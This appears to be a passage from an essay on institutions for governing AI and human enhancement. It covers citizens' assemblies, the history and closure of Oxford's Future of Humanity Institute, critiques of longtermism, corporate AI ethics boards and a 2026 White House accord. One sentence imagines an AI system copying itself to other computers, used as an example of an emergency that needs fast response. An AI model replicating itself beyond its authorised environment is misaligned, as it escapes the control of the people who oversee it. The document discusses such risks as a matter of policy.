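One good argument for leaving decisions to experts is that some evidence is too dangerous to show to a hundred members of the public. An assembly, like an ethics commission, would have to rely on a summary from people with access to that evidence. It could decide how much risk a laboratory may impose on its neighbours without knowing the details, but it would need to know whether the danger is real. A few members could obtain security clearance and check the summary, but the others would then have to trust those members.

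Technical difficulty is a weaker objection, since juries already decide cases about DNA and fraud after hearing experts who disagree. Cremer and Kemp go further and claim that diverse groups reason better. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. That result assumes that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. It could apply when an assembly estimates how a virus might escape, but not when it decides whether people should accept the risk, because members may have different goals.

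The hardest objection to answer is that assemblies are slow. An assembly needs months to recruit members and hear evidence, and a government that discovered an AI system copying itself to other computers might have only hours to respond. But most emergency decisions apply rules written earlier. An assembly could decide in advance what officials may shut down without a court order, how long the power lasts and who reviews its use. This would also partly address Cremer and Kemp's worry about emergency powers, because the limits would be set before an emergency made people afraid.

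### How a citizens' assembly works

The organisers usually begin by posting invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. Only a small share accept, and a second lottery picks members from them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinions. Over several weekends the members hear experts and campaigners, question them, and talk in small groups with a facilitator who keeps anyone from dominating. They then draft recommendations and vote, often by secret ballot.

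Matching on age and education doesn't remove every difference between people who accept the invitation and people who decline it. Those who accept may be more interested in politics or more trusting of government. Small assemblies can also differ from the population by chance. If half the population holds some view, a random group of 100 would usually contain between 40 and 60 people who hold it. An experience shared by 2% of the population has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of being absent from a random assembly of 100, and about a 65% chance of being absent from a jury of 21.

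Ireland has taken citizens' assemblies more seriously than most countries. An assembly that began in 2016 considered abortion, among other subjects, and 87% of the members who voted said the constitutional ban should not stay as it was. The government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. A later assembly on gender equality recommended changing the constitution's wording on the family and on care in the home. In 2024, about 68% of voters rejected the government's amendment on the family and about 74% rejected its amendment on care. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the result isn't a direct test of the recommendations, but it does show that a government can't assume the public will agree with an assembly.

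### Juries on embryo editing and on AI

In September 2022 a British citizens' jury considered whether the government should ever think about changing the law to allow doctors to edit embryos' genes to prevent serious genetic conditions. The organisers recruited 21 people with personal experience of such conditions. After four days of evidence and discussion, a large majority said yes, with conditions, and a minority remained opposed. The jury showed that people who live with genetic conditions disagree about editing, and why. Its verdict does not represent British public opinion, because the organisers deliberately excluded most of the public. The descendants of an edited embryo, who would inherit the change and so have the greatest stake, could not take part either.

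In 2019, two British juries on AI, each with 18 members and lasting five days, chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because a rejected applicant can learn from one. A poll that asked people whether AI should be explainable would probably have missed this distinction. Thirty-six people are too few to measure national opinion, but both juries gave reasons that a regulator can judge on their merits.

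In 2023 Meta, which builds AI systems, paid for an online deliberation by about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, run with researchers at Stanford University. Most participants accepted that a chatbot may use past conversations to improve its answers if it tells the user. The sample was far larger than a jury's, and the researchers surveyed participants before and after. But Meta had an interest in the subject, and it could choose to ask how chatbots should behave without asking whether anyone should build superintelligence.

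### What a change of opinion can show

Suppose an assembly of 100 people considers heritable gene editing. The organisers also survey 100 similar people who stay at home.

| Group | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly members | 45% | 60% | +15 points |
| People who stayed at home | 44% | 52% | +8 points |

The 15-point rise in support for editing could mean that 25% of the members moved towards it and 10% moved away, though a newspaper would report that 15% changed their minds. Support also rose among the people at home, perhaps because a treated child was in the news, so the assembly explains only about seven points of the members' rise. With groups this small, seven points could easily be chance.

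Even a large and reliable shift has several possible causes. The members may have learned something, a persuasive doctor may have spoken last, or shy members may have followed confident ones. Organisers could run two assemblies with different witnesses and compare the results. If both moved the same way, the particular witnesses would be a less likely explanation. If they moved in opposite directions, the main lesson for the government would be that the result depends on who chooses the witnesses.

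A genuine change of opinion shows what some people concluded after hearing particular evidence, but not that they are right or that other voters agree. A government testing whether there was "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence could therefore hold several assemblies, publish their reasons and let everyone vote in a referendum. Ruth's constituents still couldn't take part, but the assemblies could hear from her as a witness, along with somebody who thinks she has misunderstood what people in 2200 will need.

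## Independent institutes and company ethics boards

A citizens' assembly on superintelligence would hear most of its technical evidence from people who work for universities, foundations or AI companies. Governments also consult them directly, often because no civil servant knows the subject as well. How far to trust their advice depends partly on who has power over them.

### Four tests

To judge how independent an advisory body is, it helps to ask who pays for it, who appoints its members, who chooses the questions it works on, and who can suppress its findings by editing a report, withholding it or closing the body before it publishes.

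A body can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a manufacturer pays ten university teams to study whether its brain implant changes people's personalities. The universities choose the researchers, and the researchers choose their methods, but the manufacturer may withhold any result. The implant does change people's personalities, and seven teams detect the change. The manufacturer publishes only the other three studies. Every researcher was honest, but a minister who read the published work would find only three studies, all reporting no effect.

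The American Enterprise Institute's private council on AI, for example, is independent of the President but not of the institute that hosts it. A body could also pass all four tests even if all its members held the same unusual values.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, studied human enhancement, AI and existential risk together for longer than most bodies have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history, which Sandberg warns is not unbiased.

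FHI's first large project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of improving people's thinking. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published a "reversal test" for objections to such improvements. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Anyone who opposes both changes must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and should explain why. There may be a good reason, such as harm to other abilities, but being used to the present level isn't one.

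By about 2010 the debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and FHI turned to existential risk and AI. Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

FHI researchers also estimated an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards had a one in 14,000 chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving its roughly 200,000 years so far. The annual natural risk is therefore almost certainly below one in 14,000, or about 0.7% a century. Anyone who puts this century's total risk at several per cent must think that human activity causes most of it.

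Another result shows how well-meaning people can cause a disaster when each decides independently. Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a virus more lethal, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 5% chance of misjudging this, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the "unilateralist's curse". They recommended that people in this position defer to the group or, better, create an institution to coordinate them.

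FHI staff gave evidence to the British Parliament and spoke at the United Nations, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In 2021 FHI researchers helped write a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Invitations are weak evidence of influence. Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book as prime minister, but a leader can quote a book without changing policy. The junior researchers seconded to government probably had more direct effect, though that effect is hard to trace.

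Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Funders set some of the questions FHI studied in those years. For example, Amlin paid for research on whether insurers' shared models could cause a financial crisis, which Sandberg considers useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

In 2017 and 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted FHI £14.9 million, more than three times the combined total from those earlier donors. The money was unrestricted, so FHI could choose what to study. But Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, which had developed partly at FHI. A foundation that shares a group's outlook doesn't need to direct its research, because it can choose to fund people who would already study what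 it wants studied.

### How Oxford closed it

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a long quarrel between the institute and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which the institute was part of. The account relies heavily on former staff, and the magazine that published it discloses funding from Open Philanthropy.

FHI's staff complained that the rules slowed them down. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails. The faculty complained that people at FHI ignored the rules by using private email, travelling without risk assessments and forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty with the bill. In 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Much of the largest grant went unspent, and FHI couldn't accept money to extend its forecasts of the pandemic.

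In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and apologised for it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. It closed FHI on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision.

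The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggests that another scandal may have contributed to FHI's closure, the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism. It offers no evidence for this. Oxford had frozen hiring two years before his company collapsed, so the scandal can't have started the quarrel, though it may have hastened the closure. Sandberg accepts part of the blame, since FHI put too little effort into university politics.

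There is no sign that Oxford ever stopped FHI from publishing a finding. But whoever controls an institute's contracts can prevent all its future findings without censoring any, and FHI's wealth did not protect it. Its AI governance group left the university in 2021 and has continued as an independent organisation.

### The Cambridge centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge opened in 2012, with a former FHI administrator as its first executive director. In November 2023 the university joined it with two AI research centres to form the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the university's announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The centre's researchers have worked on nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and volcanoes that could cut global communications, and some advise on policy in Britain and Europe.

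Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the centre and gave it early funding, so it too began with a donor who held strong views on the subject. The wider institute has more varied commitments. Its director at the launch, the philosopher Stephen Cave, argues against living forever, whereas FHI's founder came from a movement that hoped to abolish ageing. Luke Kemp was working at the Cambridge centre when he and Carla Zoe Cremer attacked the field's "techno-utopian approach", which is good evidence that the centre's researchers could publish criticism of their own field.

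Joining a larger institute makes a small centre harder to isolate and perhaps harder to close. It also brings new interests, because one of the three partners develops AI systems, and colleagues there might lose their work if the centre recommended a broad halt to AI research.

### Whether the advice carried a philosophy with it

The best-known critic of this work is the philosopher Émile Torres, who once defended longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Torres's essay in Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), opens with a remark by Tallinn that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". A flood that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover can look minor when compared with existential risks. In *Against longtermism*, Torres argues that putting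 humanity's "potential" above everything else could make harm to actual people more likely.

Torres also connects the field to eugenics. According to Anthony's *'Eugenics on steroids'*, Torres points to a paper on existential risk that Bostrom wrote six years after the 1996 email. In it, Bostrom considered whether humanity might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species" if intellectual people had fewer children. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have since made the same charge against the companies trying to build AI as capable as people, in a paper summarised on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

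Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how such ideas might have reached governments. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised his movement to win public support by stressing safety and fairness. Bostrom and others then presented AI and biotechnology as dangers to manage. They also described these technologies as inevitable, which left only the question of how to build them safely. Gleiberman argues that the warnings protected the project from criticism, and that effective altruism became "a Trojan horse for transhumanism".

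The argument has three premises: that the founders were transhumanists, that their values shaped their concepts, and that governments adopted those values along with the advice. The first is plainly true. Bostrom and Sandberg encountered the transhumanist movement in the 1990s, and Sandberg writes that FHI hoped for "wondrous and desirable posthumanities".

The second claim is partly true. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a future in space could contain so many happy lives that any delay wastes an enormous amount of value. If that future lasted a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of it, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth, a million times as much. So the argument favours caution over speed. But under this argument, as under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, never building the technology would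 be a disaster.

The third premise is the weakest. Governments mostly took up pandemics, nuclear weapons and unsafe AI, which people can fear without wanting to colonise space. Gleiberman shows that the same people held the old goals and used the new language, but it doesn't follow that they used the language to hide the goals. People can come to fear a technology because they have thought about it for a long time. Some of the same people now campaign for bans, though the best-known treaty plan is against the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which leaves room for creating it later.

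Defenders have replied to Torres on several points. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* argues that Torres quotes selectively. Torres cites Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk deserves the first four places on a list of priorities, but omits his opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The omission matters because Bostrom was describing what follows from one moral theory. Torres's reply, *A harmful idea*, notes that one defender, Avital Balwit, worked at FHI. Her work there is a reason to check her claims, but it doesn't refute them.

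*Remarks about longtermism* argues that the movement doesn't have much power compared with capitalism or feminism, and that Elon Musk's $1.5 million donation to FHI is poor evidence of such power. This argument is weaker now that presidents and senators argue about superintelligence, although their interest doesn't show that they have adopted longtermism. Sandberg also told Farsight that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. Torres's worry is about where the doctrine could lead, so Sandberg's experience can't settle it.

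A minister can ask whether each recommendation would make sense to someone who rejects the adviser's philosophy, without having to settle the history. FHI's work on tracing an engineered virus to the laboratory it came from easily passes this test. Advice that no ban on superintelligence should ever be permanent might not, so she should ask for an argument that doesn't depend on posthumans.

### Why medical ethics may not transfer to AI

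Companies that write ethical principles for AI often produce something close to the principles of medicine. Mittelstadt (2019) notes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, which seemed to agree. He argues that this agreement is misleading because AI development lacks four things that make the principles work in medicine.

A doctor and her patient both want the patient to be healthy, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient first. A programmer whose software ranks job applicants has no similar duty to them, and works for an employer who wants to hire cheaply.

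Medicine's long professional history has also given doctors shared standards of good conduct. Programmers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable tradition.

There are also proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as consent procedures and hospital ethics committees. If a bank tells a programmer only to make its lending software "fair", she still has to choose between approving everyone who would repay and approving the same number of people in each district. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one district would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in another. Software that predicted this perfectly would approve 60 and 40. To approve 50 in each district, it would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not.

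The last difference is accountability. A doctor who harms patients through misconduct can lose her licence, but most programmers are not licensed. Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement.

His comparison is fair to ordinary medicine, but it overstates medicine's strengths in two respects. The common aim disappears when doctors enhance healthy people such as Marta, and professional history didn't protect the men in the Tuskegee study. Legislation and outside review came only after that scandal, which suggests that accountability matters more than tradition.

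In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) argue that bioethics succeeded because its debates led to laws, professional councils and penalties, while AI ethics has mostly led to more guidelines. In a review they cite, 98% of the documents on AI ethics imposed no legal obligation, and only 18.7% of those from governments proposed binding rules.

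In a controlled study, 63 students and 105 professional developers faced ethical dilemmas about software. The researchers found no evidence that a leading computing association's code of ethics influenced their decisions. Answers to invented dilemmas may differ from decisions at work, but interviews at three Finnish health start-ups were consistent with this finding. Developers there had concerns but no clear method for acting on them, and one described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule.

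Corrêa and colleagues want governments to regulate software development as a profession. Licensing would give a programmer a reason to refuse a dangerous order, since obeying could end her career. It would do less to stop the company, which could look for someone more willing or move the work abroad. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which puts binding duties on companies instead of individual programmers. The Act partly fills the gap in accountability, but it doesn't give developers a common aim.

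### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former American diplomat. They were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Google chose the members, did not pay them and could close the council at any time.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

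*How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 guide for companies by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides the problem into five choices, each with several options. Some of these choices would have mattered much more than others for Google's council.

| Design choice | What Google did | An alternative | Probable effect in April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | General advice | Reviewing particular products before release | Small, though a useful council is harder to abandon |
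| Legal structure | A group that Google could dissolve | A separate body with its own funds | Large, since Google could not have closed it alone |
| Members | Google announced all eight at once | A few respected members choose the rest after consultation | Large, but the direction is uncertain |
| Decisions | Advice only | Binding decisions on some questions | None, because the council never met |
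| Resources | Four meetings and no pay | Staff, pay and access to information | None on the closure, but better advice later |

Facebook, now Meta, made the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts separate from the company. In 2019 it put $130 million into a trust to fund the board. If Google had done the same for its council, the employees' petition would have gone to a body that the company couldn't simply dissolve. The council might still have collapsed if enough members had resigned.

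If Google had consulted people before making the appointments, it would have learned of the objections to James earlier. It could then have left her out, which would have satisfied many employees but given conservatives a reason to distrust the council, or appointed her and defended the choice in advance. A council limited to people the company's staff find acceptable also fails the second test of independence, because those who build the technology would have a veto over who judges it.

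An advisory board without a veto can still put public pressure on a company that ignores its advice. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser weapons, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones that could be used in schools. Its ethics board had recently voted against a much smaller trial. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project.

### Boards with power over directors

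Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can influence who runs the company, whereas Google's council could only have given advice. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the Trust's five members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who then choose their successors in consultation with the company.

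The Trust is weaker on the fourth test because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without its consent. This protects investors against reckless trustees, but the Trust's authority may be least secure when a decision would cost shareholders the most.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board later controlled the commercial company it created. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

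On paper, that board did well on all four tests. Its directors could choose their successors and decide which questions to consider, and no shareholder could overrule them. Independence lets a board reach an unwelcome decision, but the board still needs other people's support to carry it out. These directors couldn't run the company without its staff, and they never gave the public a full explanation, which might have won them support.

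When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the commercial company and the right to appoint its directors. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release. The two boards had mostly the same members, so the Foundation would often be checking its own members' work. That month OpenAI also chose eight specialists for an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The council resembles Google's council more than Anthropic's Trust, because it gives advice and OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions.

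### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

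Auditors could be more useful than another advisory council because they examine records and systems instead of waiting for a company to ask for advice, but their independence depends on who hires them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for other services, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading.

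Suppose an AI company pays its auditor €5 million a year and would keep the firm for ten years if it never reported anything serious. The auditor finds a dangerous flaw. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the flaw will come to light and cost the firm €300 million. Silence is then worth €50 million in fees and costs €30 million on average, so a firm that cared only about money would say nothing. In general, with an annual fee *f*, *n* years of future work, a probability *q* of exposure and a penalty *D*, silence pays when

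*nf* > *qD*.

Raising the penalty would help with ordinary flaws but not with one that could kill everyone, and the deferred pensions proposed for an upper house have the same limitation. A better remedy is to make the auditor's fees independent of its verdict. For example, someone outside the company could appoint the auditor for a fixed term and pay it from a fund that all six companies contribute to. The board committees could do part of this work, as independent directors have done for the financial audits of American listed companies since 2002, but only if their members would keep their seats after delaying a profitable release. The auditor should also have the right to send its findings directly to a public regulator, so that the company can't hold them back.
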